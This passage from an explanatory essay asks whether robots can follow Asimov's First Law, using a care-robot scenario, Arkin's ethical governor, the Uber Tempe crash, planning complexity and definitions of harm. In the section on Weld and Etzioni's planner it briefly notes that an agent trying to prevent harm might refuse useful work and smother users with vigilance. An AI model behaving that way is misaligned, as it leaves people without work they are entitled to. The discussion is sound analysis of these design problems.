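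This answer is reasonable for two skiers, but it does not help a robot with one patient. If the robot lets two doubtful reaches pass, each with a 4 per cent chance of an overdose, the same woman bears both risks, and her chance of harm is 7.84 per cent. After 17 such reaches it is about 50 per cent, even though the robot stayed within its limit every time.

The limit could instead apply to everything the robot does over a period, such as a month. The robot could then use up its allowance in the first week and have to treat the slightest suspicion as an emergency for the rest of the month. Whether an act was permissible would also depend on the period the designers chose. If the robot keeps taking a risk, however small, the total risk will eventually exceed any limit below certainty.

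Comparing expected harms and benefits avoids the inconsistency because they can be added together. If each of two independent acts is worth its risk, then doing both is worth the combined risk. But the rule is then no longer absolute, since a large enough benefit can justify a small chance of killing someone. Hospitals already accept this whenever they prescribe a strong painkiller. A designer who wants a robot to be useful will probably have to accept it too, at least for deciding whether the rule applies.

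### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues developed the first ethical governor for armed military robots, a well-known design that combines absolute prohibitions with a threshold for perception. They demonstrated it in 2009 on a simulated drone. The governor sits between the drone's ordinary controller and its weapons and checks each attack the controller proposes.

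The governor's design assumes that perception software will give every possible target a class, such as "combatant", and a degree of certainty, which the governor compares with a threshold chosen before the mission. The governor turns this and other information into logical statements, for instance that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a hospital. It then retrieves its constraints. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are the military's instructions for a particular mission, while the obligations come only from the rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack and reports which one it was. If none applies, the drone still fires only if the governor finds an obligation to attack.

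If an attack passes both checks, the governor estimates the damage it would cause. It searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that would destroy the target with as little other damage as possible. A table sets how much other damage is acceptable for a target of a given military importance, and the governor blocks the attack if every combination would exceed that limit.

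In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, and a prohibition protected such places. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

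The governor did not have to recognise the soldiers, the cemetery or the taxi from raw images. Arkin's team called accurate target discrimination "a major assumption of this research", and Dennis and Fisher note that the test scenarios supplied the necessary information at the start. The simulations therefore show that the governor can apply its constraints to correct statements, but not how often a real drone would produce such statements in a war.

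The computer scientist Noel Sharkey centred his criticism on this gap. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he called the governor a "back-end system" that relied on information from systems nobody had yet built. By itself, he wrote, it could not distinguish between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank". He thought robots lacked three things they would need to tell combatants from civilians. Their sensors might detect a human being but could reveal little else, such as whether the person was wounded or trying to surrender. The laws of war contained no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. And robots had no common sense or battlefield awareness to help them with doubtful cases.

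Sharkey's example of a machine with a weak ability to discriminate is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal. It checks the signal against a database and dives into the radar if it is not friendly. The Harpy cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft battery from one on the roof of a school. It may classify the signal correctly, but the rule it would need to obey is about the people near the radar, and it has no information about them.

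*Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013) adds that the name "ethical governor" is misleading because it describes what the designers hope for. The article makes the same complaint about a variable called "guilt" in another part of Arkin's work. The variable is a single number that rises with each violation people report to the machine, and the weapons shut off when it reaches a maximum. A plainer name, such as "weapons disabler", would not suggest that the machine had understood what it did.

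Arkin accepted much of the technical criticism. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* lists target discrimination and the recognition of people who are out of the fight among the "profound technological challenges", and describes his own research as baby steps. But he did not think robots had to be perfect. Soldiers shoot civilians out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, and in his view a robot that made fewer such mistakes would save lives. He expected robots to achieve this eventually, in narrow and well-defined situations. In a chapter for a United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs collection, UNODA (2017), he wrote that the use of such ethical systems in battle was "likely a decade or two away".

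His best argument is that a robot can have a much higher threshold for shooting than a soldier. A soldier who waits to make sure that a figure in a doorway is an enemy may be killed, so he has a reason to shoot on weaker evidence. A robot does not need to protect itself, so in the formula its own destruction adds very little to *H*, the harm that shooting would prevent. This is a real advantage even if the robot sees no better than a human.

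A threshold works only if the robot's certainty can be trusted. Engineers call a system calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of the claims it is 90 per cent certain of are true. A badly calibrated robot may be 99 per cent certain that a shepherd with a stick is a combatant, and it will then shoot him even if the threshold is very high. Sharkey's objection therefore still applies. He and Arkin agree that the governor depends on perception it does not have, but Sharkey suspected that discrimination at a human level might be beyond any practical computer, whereas Arkin saw no fundamental scientific barrier.

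More recent assessments of autonomous weapons also differ. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2025) calls present-day systems an impressive feat of design despite their "very real limitations". His definition includes ordinary weapons that have existed for decades, if they select and attack targets without further human input. Many of these recognise a narrow class of military object, which is easier than recognising a civilian. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose a method for assessing a weapon's legal and ethical readiness, with the aim of reducing harm to civilians.

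Arkin and another group of colleagues later adapted the governor to health care. People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, so their caregivers miss signs of how they feel, and the relationship can suffer. The adapted governor monitors conversations between patient and caregiver for cues such as a raised voice, and has a small robot step in with a remark or a gesture. A raised voice is weak evidence of a quarrel, since one of them may be hard of hearing. But an unnecessary gesture from a small robot does little damage, so a low threshold for stepping in is reasonable here, though it would not be for a drone.

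### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her in the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
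|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
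| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors worked. Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system reported no faults during the trip. The problem was in how the system converted measurements into statements, because it never produced the statement that there was a pedestrian on the road.

The software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and the typical goal of objects in its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that an unknown object had no goal either, so the software assumed it would stay where it was. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but each time the software reclassified her, it lost the record of positions that would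 have shown this.

Labeling her a pedestrian might not have been enough to save her. The software assigned pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. It could still have predicted from her speed that she would cross, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian. KPBS (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". In effect, the designers used a traffic rule about where people ought to cross to predict where they would cross.

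When the software placed a bicycle in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, it withheld emergency braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard, or the human operator time to take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began, and she was looking down at her phone, which was playing a television show. By the end of the delay, braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the software did not brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

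The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's inadequate safety culture. Like the care robot's threshold, the delay traded misses against false alarms. Uber's engineers accepted a slower response to real emergencies in return for fewer needless responses, and they relied on the operator to compensate. That could be sensible with an attentive operator, but it left Herzberg unprotected when the operator looked away.

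An explicit rule against injuring people would not have helped if it had been applied to the same statements. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of them placed anything in the car's path, so the rule would have given no basis for slowing the car. Even then, the software treated an object in the path as stationary and planned to steer around it.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's own estimate for a case whose details its engineers already knew, so it doesn't show how the new version would handle a person whose appearance or movements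 nobody had planned for.

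## Can a machine predict the consequences a rule forbids?

The First Law's ban on injuring people covers only what the robot does, but the words "through inaction" extend the law to every harm the robot could have prevented. At nine in the evening the care robot has to attend to the pill bottle, but the same clause covers the loose rug beside the bed, the pan the woman may have left on the stove and the supper she didn't eat. Since the law protects any human being, it also covers the neighbour on the icy steps outside. To stand still without breaking the law, the robot has to know that none of these will lead to a harm it could have prevented.

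Without the inaction clause, a machine could obey by switching itself off. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, a study of how much computation different moral theories require, remarks that doing nothing might be a machine's best way to follow the rule "do not harm others".

### The battery and the bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett tells a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

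The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes as the robot starts a proof about how often the wheels will turn. The designers then teach a third robot, R2D1, to recognise which implications are irrelevant and ignore them. The bomb explodes while R2D1 sits outside the room, listing thousands of implications to ignore.

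The care robot could make R1's mistake by taking the bottle away when the woman already has two tablets in her other hand. It could also make R1D1's mistake by still working out what would happen to the bedspread while she swallows the tablets.

Dennett calls this difficulty the frame problem, but the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who coined the term, meant something narrower. A robot that reasons in logic needs statements about what each action changes. The statement "pulling the wagon moves the wagon" does not imply that the walls keep their colour. With 20 actions and 500 facts, programmers might have to write up to 10,000 statements, nearly all of them to specify that a particular action does not change a particular fact.

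The obvious remedy is to assume by default that a fact stays as it was unless something changes it. This turned out to be hard to express in logic. In a well-known example from 1987, the Yale shooting problem, someone loads a gun, waits and fires it at a victim. The victim should die, but a program that looks for the story with the fewest exceptions to the default finds two equally good ones. In one, the shot kills the victim, and in the other, the gun unloads itself during the wait and the victim lives. Researchers eventually found ways to exclude the second story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes several solutions that are adequate for logic-based AI, and calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

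With these solutions, a robot can draw the right conclusions from a description of what its actions do. But somebody still has to write that description and foresee that pulling a wagon moves whatever is on it. The robot must then search everything it has stored and find the relevant facts before the bomb explodes. Dennett is interested in this broader problem, though he offers no solution. He gives the example of a midnight snack. To make a turkey sandwich and pour a beer, a person has to know that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, and that a hand holding the mayonnaise jar cannot also spread the mayonnaise. People know a vast number of such things and use the right ones without noticing.

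### A planner with a First Law

Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics* (1994) was an early attempt to turn Asimov's rule into something a program could check. In its main example, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files without first copying them to tape.

The agent is a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal. Instead of defining harm in general, Weld and Etzioni introduced two conditions on the planner's sequences. Let *W*₀ be the state of the world at the start, *W*ⱼ the state after the *j*th action and *W*ₙ the state at the end. For any condition *C*:

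- dont-disturb(*C*): if *C* is true in *W*₀, it must be true in every *W*ⱼ.
- restore(*C*): if *C* is true in *W*₀, it must be true in *W*ₙ, unless the goal itself requires *C* to be false.

To protect the files, *C* could be "this file still exists or a copy of it is on tape", applied to each file separately. A restore condition suits less important matters, such as closing drawers or compressing files again after use. The agent must refuse any order it can't carry out without breaking a dont-disturb condition, but an order takes priority over a restore condition.

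Both conditions are judged against the starting state, so the agent doesn't have to protect a private file that everyone can already read. Using this baseline also avoids a technical problem, because checking whether a set of ordinary constraints is consistent can be undecidable. Dont-disturb conditions can never contradict each other, since an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all.

When a new action threatens a dont-disturb condition, the planner has four options. It can add the action anyway if the threatening effect was already true at the start. It can make sure that, if the action has that effect only in certain circumstances, those circumstances don't arise. It can add a step that keeps the condition true in another way, such as copying a file to tape before deleting it. Otherwise, it must reject the action and look for a different one.

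Checking for a threat takes little computation. If the action's effects have *e* parts and the condition has *c*, the time is proportional to *e* × *c*, so effects with 20 parts and a condition with 50 need about 1,000 comparisons. Searching for a safe plan can take far more. Rejecting actions leaves fewer plans to examine, but the planner may have to consider much longer plans to find a safe one, and it may never stop. Tidying up also takes little computation as long as most actions are easy to reverse. Weld and Etzioni also considered requiring the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but to satisfy this condition the agent might have to examine every plan that achieves the goal.

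These computing requirements assume that the agent knows everything relevant about the starting state, that every action has a completely predictable result, and that nothing changes unless the agent changes it. They also assume that programmers list all the effects of each action by hand, so the agent would avoid R1's mistake only if the programmers had remembered the bomb. The bedroom case doesn't fit these assumptions, because the woman also acts and the danger comes from what she does.

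The two conditions also do not cover harm through inaction. If the woman takes a second dose while the robot stands still, the robot has disturbed nothing. Weld and Etzioni suggested adding a name, such as Sam's, to each condition, so that an agent could try to stop Sam from breaking it. They warned that the agent would not know what Sam was trying to do, and might tidy away things he was still using. Sam would probably find its vigilance extremely annoying. An agent with incomplete information might also refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent. They thought any attempt to formalise this half of the First Law in a complex world would be "fraught with difficulties".

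### A trillion plans

Suppose the care robot has ten possible actions at each step and considers plans of twelve steps. That makes 10¹², or a trillion, plans. At a million plans a second, checking them all takes about 11.6 days. With twenty steps there are 10²⁰ plans, and the search takes about three million years. A computer a thousand times faster could plan only three steps further in the same time.

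Twelve steps is a plausible number. Turning on the light, fetching the woman's hearing aid, waiting for her to put it in and telling her about the earlier dose already takes four. The consequence engines in Bristol avoided the problem by simulating only one action ahead.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as *n*² or *n*³. If the time grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ does, the problem is intractable, and faster hardware helps little.

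Stenseke shows that the difficulty would remain even with perfect foresight. He imagines an oracle, a device that instantly gives the moral value of any plan's outcome. A machine that has to choose one of *n* actions can quickly ask about each. If it can combine actions, it has to ask about 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, because the value of a combination can differ from the sum of its parts. The order can also matter. Speaking to the woman before she puts in her hearing aid, for example, does not have the same effect as speaking to her afterwards. If each action is used at most once, four actions give 15 combinations and 64 ordered plans, and ten give 1,023 combinations and almost ten million ordered plans.

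Real machines have no oracle and must estimate the outcomes. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Calculating an exact probability in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a method that is always fast. Approximating the probability to a guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard. But the difficulty depends on the network's structure, and the calculation is easy in a simple chain, where each event depends only on the one before.

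Another of Stenseke's examples is close to the inaction clause. A kindergarten manager has more children than babysitters and must decide which children to watch. A babysitter knows what the child in front of her is doing, but the others may be getting into mischief. Mathematicians call this the restless bandit problem, and have shown that even approximating the best policy is intractable in general. A robot that must prevent harm to everyone on a hospital ward has the same problem, because it loses track of the other patients while it attends to one.

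Judging actions by duties can take much less computation than judging them by outcomes. Stenseke reports a 2020 study by Lindner and colleagues of how hard it is to judge whether a given plan is permissible. Under a duty-based theory, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. For utilitarianism, which requires the best overall outcome, the task is PSPACE-complete, and for principles based on avoiding harm it is co-NP-complete. All known methods for either type of problem take exponential time in the worst case. The First Law forbids outcomes, so it is closer to the harm-avoidance principles than to a list of forbidden acts, even though it looks like a simple rule.

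Stenseke adds that even simple rules take little computation only because someone has already worked out what the machine should do. A machine can look up "in situation X, do Y" almost instantly, but it must identify X correctly, and Y must be a suitable response to every instance of X. To ensure this, the designers need to know a great deal about the situations the machine will meet.

From these and similar results, Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This is reasonable for a machine that must find the best action in every possible situation, but it does not show that a particular robot will fail at a particular bedside. The results describe how much harder the worst cases get as problems grow, and Stenseke accepts that intractability may do no harm in practice when there are only four actions to choose from. He also says that an analysis of a self-driving car's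 moral competence offers little insight unless it is based on that car's capacities. Many of the results also depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems whose solutions are quick to check cannot be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

A designer can therefore make the problem tractable by simplifying it, but the simplified problem may not match the real one. If the designer leaves the woman's hearing aid out of the model, the robot will quickly find the plan that would be best if she could hear without it.

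### The trolley and the halting problem

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue that machines face a limit that no increase in computing power could remove. They use variations on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from one group of people towards another.

In the simplest version of the trolley case, the trolley is heading for children, and the only other track has workers on it. Neither choice is clearly right. In two other versions, one choice is right but hard to recognise. The trolley is heading for an empty track, and a villainess stands at the switch, ready to send it towards the workers. The only way to stop her is to shoot her. In one version, she is about to change her mind. In the other, she is already pulling the lever, but the switch has rusted and will not move. In both, the shot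 would injure her for nothing. A human would have the same difficulty as a machine, because nobody at the scene knows what she will decide or that the switch is stuck.

In the final version, the villainess, who says she has reformed, has written the software for a new automatic switch, and she hands over the complete code. A robot must hold her until it determines whether the code could ever send a train onto a track where people are working. It must then release her if the code is safe and keep holding her if it is not. The code determines which choice is right, but no program can choose correctly for all the code she might have written.

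The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Suppose that a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own code, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D. This contradicts the assumption that H is right in every case, so H cannot exist.

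Englert and colleagues build the halting problem into the switch software. Take any program B with a fixed input. When the switch software receives a signal *n* digits long, it runs B for *n* steps. If B stops within those steps, the software sends the train towards the workers. Otherwise, it finishes harmlessly. Each run is short, so the robot never waits long for the software to finish. But a signal that leads to disaster exists only if B eventually stops. A robot that could always recognise dangerous switch software could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

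The proof rules out a program that judges all possible software correctly, but a robot may still be able to judge the software it has been given. Many programs are easy to check, such as those without loops or jumps, which always stop. The robot could also refuse to release the engineer until she supplies a proof that her code is safe, in a form a computer can check. It would then sometimes detain someone whose code was safe but who had no proof. Englert and colleagues recommend requiring the makers of intelligent machines to supply such proofs.

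The argument also depends on signals having unlimited length. If the switch accepts only signals of 20 binary digits, there are 1,048,576 of them, and the robot can test each one. With 60 digits there are about 10¹⁸, and testing them at a million a second would take some 36,500 years. The problem is intractable for a robot that tries every signal, but it is still decidable. When a task has a finite number of cases and each one ends within a known time, an algorithm that gives the right answer always exists, although it may be too slow to use.

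The care robot has to predict whether one woman will swallow two tablets in the next minute, which does not require it to analyse arbitrary software. It is more likely to fail because it lacks a fact, like the person who shoots the villainess at the rusted switch.

Englert and colleagues accept that the undecidable cases might be rare and artificial. They also worry that governments could misuse the theorem by excusing a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon as a "provably unavoidable" exception. The theorem would not support that excuse, because it shows only that any algorithm that has to judge all software must sometimes fail. A government would still have to show that this particular failure was unavoidable.

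### What other people will do

In the story of the villainess who changes her mind, even a complete description of the scene might not be enough to predict what she will do next. A robot that looks after people constantly faces this uncertainty, and its own actions add to it. Suppose it predicts that the woman will take another five seconds to open the bottle, and it reaches out to stop her. She sees the arm coming and swallows the tablets at once. The prediction may have been correct when the robot made it, but the robot changed what she did by acting on it.

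Stenseke discusses a game theory result by Foster and Young (2001), which shows that in some situations rational players cannot choose the best action given their beliefs and also have correct beliefs about each other. If one player acts first and the other can see what they did, the first player's action can make the prediction it was based on false.

A robot could try to take this into account by modelling what the woman thinks it will do and what she thinks it expects of her. The computation required grows quickly. In one standard method, a machine that considers four models of the other person at each of four levels has to solve 256 planning problems, each of them intractable in general.

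A machine may not need so many levels of reasoning. Stenseke cites a study in which people playing a variety of games reasoned, on average, only about 1.5 levels deep. In other experiments, computer players gained no notable advantage from going beyond two levels in games including rock-paper-scissors. The woman in the bedroom is probably not trying to outwit her robot, so a simple model of her habits may predict her behavior well on most evenings, though it will do worse when she is confused about the time. The robot could also make her choice easier to predict by asking her to hand over the bottle. If she agrees, it has less to guess.

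### Learning to predict

Engineers can train a neural network to predict the effects of actions instead of writing them all down. Such a network, called a learned world model, learns from recordings, such as video, how scenes usually develop. Given the present scene, and often a proposed action, it predicts what will come next. Its designers don't have to state that walls keep their colour. If the training videos show many loaded carts, the network can learn that the load moves with the cart. A robot using it might then avoid R1's mistake even if nobody had thought of bombs.

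Neural networks that learn to predict consequences are a real advance on the hand-written lists that Weld and Etzioni needed. Theoretical results about learning are a poor guide to what these networks can do. Stenseke points out that many learning problems are provably hard in general, yet neural networks often perform well on new cases, and nobody has a rigorous explanation of why. He also notes that trial-and-error learning has worked best in games, where the state of play is easy to represent and the score is clear. A care robot cannot learn about overdoses by trial and error, so it would have to learn from recordings or simulations.

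Small errors also add up over a long forecast, as they do across the robot's six operations. If a model has a 99 per cent chance of predicting each second correctly, and a single error ruins the rest, it gets a whole minute right only about 55 per cent of the time. Frequent corrections help, as they did for the e-pucks, but only while the robot still has time to act on them.

Predicting what people will do is also difficult because it often depends on things a camera cannot see. A model trained mostly on ordinary evenings will predict that a woman takes an ordinary dose of her tablets unless it also receives her medication record. A realistic video it generates of her swallowing them safely is therefore weak evidence that she will be safe. To test the model, designers would have to compare its predictions with what happened in similar cases, especially the rare ones that ended badly.

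Even an excellent world model would leave the robot with too many plans to check, because Stenseke's count of combinations already assumes an oracle that never makes a mistake. A learned model can make each check faster or more accurate, and another network can suggest which plans to check, but the robot may still overlook the plan that would have saved her.

### How much foresight is enough?

Humans cannot examine a trillion plans either. Dennett calls the frame problem "everyone's problem, not just a problem for AI". Nurses work with incomplete information, misjudge what patients will do and decide whom to see next without solving the restless bandit problem, yet nobody concludes that they cannot follow a rule against harming patients. If imperfect foresight disqualified machines from applying moral rules, it would disqualify people too.

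Humans can't foresee everything either, which is a good answer to the claim that a machine must be perfect. But it doesn't show that any machine predicts as well as a nurse. A nurse sees at once that taking away the bottle will leave the tablets in the patient's palm. Only the kind of test that Moor proposed, covering one area of decisions at a time, can show whether a robot would see this too.

The robot does not always need the best plan. If one plan keeps everyone safe, the robot can stop searching as soon as it finds it. Weld and Etzioni chose this approach, called satisficing, partly because finding the best plan can require examining all of them. Satisficing works less well when every plan carries some risk, because the robot then has to compare the dangers. A good compromise will probably be enough most of the time, but a robot that stops searching early may miss a safer plan.

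Philosophers also reply that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. Stenseke similarly argues that a moral theory meant to guide action should require only decisions that the agent can compute with the time, memory and knowledge it has. On this view, a robot with five seconds to act has not failed in its duty if it could not have found the right action in that time.

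This is often a fair excuse for a person. But a manufacturer decides what its machine can do, so if the excuse also covered machines, a company could reduce its robot's duties by fitting a slower processor. The excuse also doesn't help the woman who took the overdose. If the robot could not have predicted the danger in time, the question is whether the company should have put it in charge of her medicines. The principle is therefore more useful for deciding which tasks to give a robot than for excusing its failures afterwards.

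The remaining reply is to choose rules that need less foresight. A robot can follow "never pull anything out of a patient's hand" by checking its next movement, without predicting what will happen an hour later. This works only if the rule describes the act without mentioning its results. Even "do not poison her", which sounds like a rule about an act, requires the robot to predict results, because handing her two tablets is harmless at one in the morning and dangerous at nine in the evening.

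Designers can go further and replace the First Law in this bedroom with a measurable rule, such as "call the nurse if she reaches for the bottle within six hours of a dose". They then make the forecast themselves, with more time and better information than the robot has. If the doctor has allowed an extra tablet one night, the rule leads to an unnecessary call, which does little damage. If the woman takes her second dose from an old packet in her handbag, the robot follows the rule but doesn't call the nurse.

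## Can a machine settle what the words of a rule mean?

Suppose the care robot could predict the next hour perfectly. If it stands still, the woman will take the second dose and damage her liver. If it pulls the bottle from her hand, it will bruise her wrist. The robot still cannot work out what the First Law requires until somebody settles whether a bruise that prevents an overdose counts as injuring her.

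A literal reading soon gives absurd results. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) applies the First Law to self-driving cars. A car that followed it literally could not brake hard to avoid a collision, because sudden braking can give the passengers whiplash. It might never leave the driveway, since traffic always carries some risk. A surgical robot could never make an incision. A literal reading can also permit too much. If only bodily injury counts as harm, a robot may lock its owner indoors for her own safety, as the students in Bergen noticed.

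Designers could add a clarification for each of these cases. Goodall calls this "a somewhat futile task", because cars will keep encountering freak accidents and new road designs, and somebody would need the moral authority to decide what is right in each one. A general definition of harm would be more useful if it gave the right answer in cases nobody had listed.

### Harm compared with what?

The most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy is that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. On this definition, hard braking does no harm when the alternative is a worse crash, and a surgeon's cut does not harm a patient who would have died without the operation.

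Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this idea into a formula. They begin with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both have a survival rate of 80 per cent, so a machine that compares only survival rates would rate them equally. Doctors prefer the first, because it never kills anyone who would have recovered without it.

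Let *y* be the outcome that occurred and *U*(*y*) its value to the person affected. Let *y*\* be an outcome that some default action, such as giving no treatment, might have led to instead. The harm is then

*h* = Σ P(*y*\* | what happened) × max(0, *U*(*y*\*) − *U*(*y*))

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *y*\*. The "max" ensures that only better alternatives count. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm of a treatment is the probability that it kills a patient who would otherwise have lived. For the treatment that can kill, this is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. For the other it is zero. A machine can subtract this harm, multiplied by a weight λ, from the value of the outcome. With any λ above zero, it chooses the harmless treatment.

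Richens and colleagues applied the formula to trial data on an antipsychotic drug and found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent. But a machine cannot calculate the probabilities from survival records alone, since both treatments in the first example produce the same records. It also needs a causal model, which represents how each action leads to its outcomes, to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

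Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. An action harms a person if it meets the first two of these conditions, and strictly harms her if it meets all three:

- The outcome is worse for her than the default level.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
- The alternative would not have led to something even worse.

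Their test for causation lets them hold some facts fixed as they actually were. In their example, a man dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. He would have died anyway, so a simple comparison implies that the heart attack did him no harm. But the cannonball did not kill him. If we keep that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him.

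We can apply both definitions to the care robot. Suppose that leaving the woman unhurt has a value of 1, a bruised wrist 0.8 and an overdose 0. Suppose also that she would have put the bottle down if the robot had asked her about the earlier dose.

| What the robot does | Counterfactual harm if the default is to do nothing | Counterfactual harm if the default is to ask her | Causal account if the default level is 1 |
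|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still, and she takes an overdose | 0 | 1 | Strict harm |
| Takes the bottle and bruises her wrist | 0 | 0.2 | Strict harm |

If the default is "do nothing", a robot that watches her swallow the tablets has done no harm, because its behaviour matches the default. The inaction clause then has no effect. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar pair of cases, in which a patient dies because somebody fails to treat him. For a passing stranger with no duty of care, the natural default is no treatment, so the stranger has only failed to help. A doctor who neglects a treatment that the guidelines require has harmed the patient, because the natural default is then the treatment. A care robot seems closer to the doctor, but somebody has to make that judgment about its role in the house before the robot can use the formula.

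Under the causal account, the bruise is a strict harm only because the robot could have asked. If the robot could only take the bottle or stand still, the bruise would still be a harm, but not a strict one, since standing still would have been worse. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a self-driving car steers its passenger, Bob, into a safety fence to avoid a more serious crash with a stationary car. The manufacturer lists two options, hitting the fence or hitting the car. Bob adds a third, alerting him so that he can steer to safety. The car harmed Bob on either list, but it strictly harmed him only if alerting him was an option. The definition shows that they disagree about which options the car had, but it does not settle who is right.

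The default level also depends on custom. In the United States, a customer who leaves no tip makes the waiter worse off than he could normally expect, so on this account she harms him, but she wouldn't in a country where nobody tips. If the woman's family regards an occasional bruise as a normal part of care and sets the default level at 0.7, the bruise no longer counts as a harm.

Both teams consider the freedom to choose a baseline an advantage, but each thinks the other's definition gives wrong answers. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. Under Richens and colleagues' formula, this is not a harm if following the guidelines is the default action. Richens and colleagues would instead compare the drug with no treatment. They reply with the example of an officer who does not try to rescue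 a drowning soldier. An enemy then shoots the soldier, and a second enemy would have shot him if the officer had tried. Beckers and colleagues' causal account holds fixed the fact that the second enemy did not fire, so under it the officer is responsible for a harm he could not have prevented.

These disputes are about unusual cases, and either definition is much better than leaving the word undefined. But a machine can use them only if somebody supplies a causal model, a scale of values and a baseline. If the model omits the fact that the woman has taken out her hearing aid for the night, the robot will wrongly conclude that it could have saved her by asking. If the scale counts only bodily injury, locking her indoors will count as harmless. The values also need not be the patient's own. Beckers and colleagues suggest that a parent's values might decide whether going without ice cream harms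 a child, and the woman's daughter may feel that her values should likewise decide what harms her mother.

### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that this kind of uncertainty affects every rule written in general words. In his example, a rule bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, a toy car or a tank that veterans want to put up as a war memorial. Hart said that general words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubt around it. Philosophers call this open texture. In the penumbra, a judge cannot find the answer in the rule and has to use discretion.

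An overdose is in the core of "harm", where the word clearly applies. The penumbra, where its application is unclear, includes a bruise caused by preventing an overdose, the embarrassment of having a machine call the nurse, and a woman's gradual loss of confidence when she no longer handles her own medicine. More careful drafting can shrink the penumbra but not remove it, because drafters cannot foresee every case. For example, a ban on "motor vehicles" clearly doesn't cover bicycles, but it leaves unclear whether motorised wheelchairs are banned.

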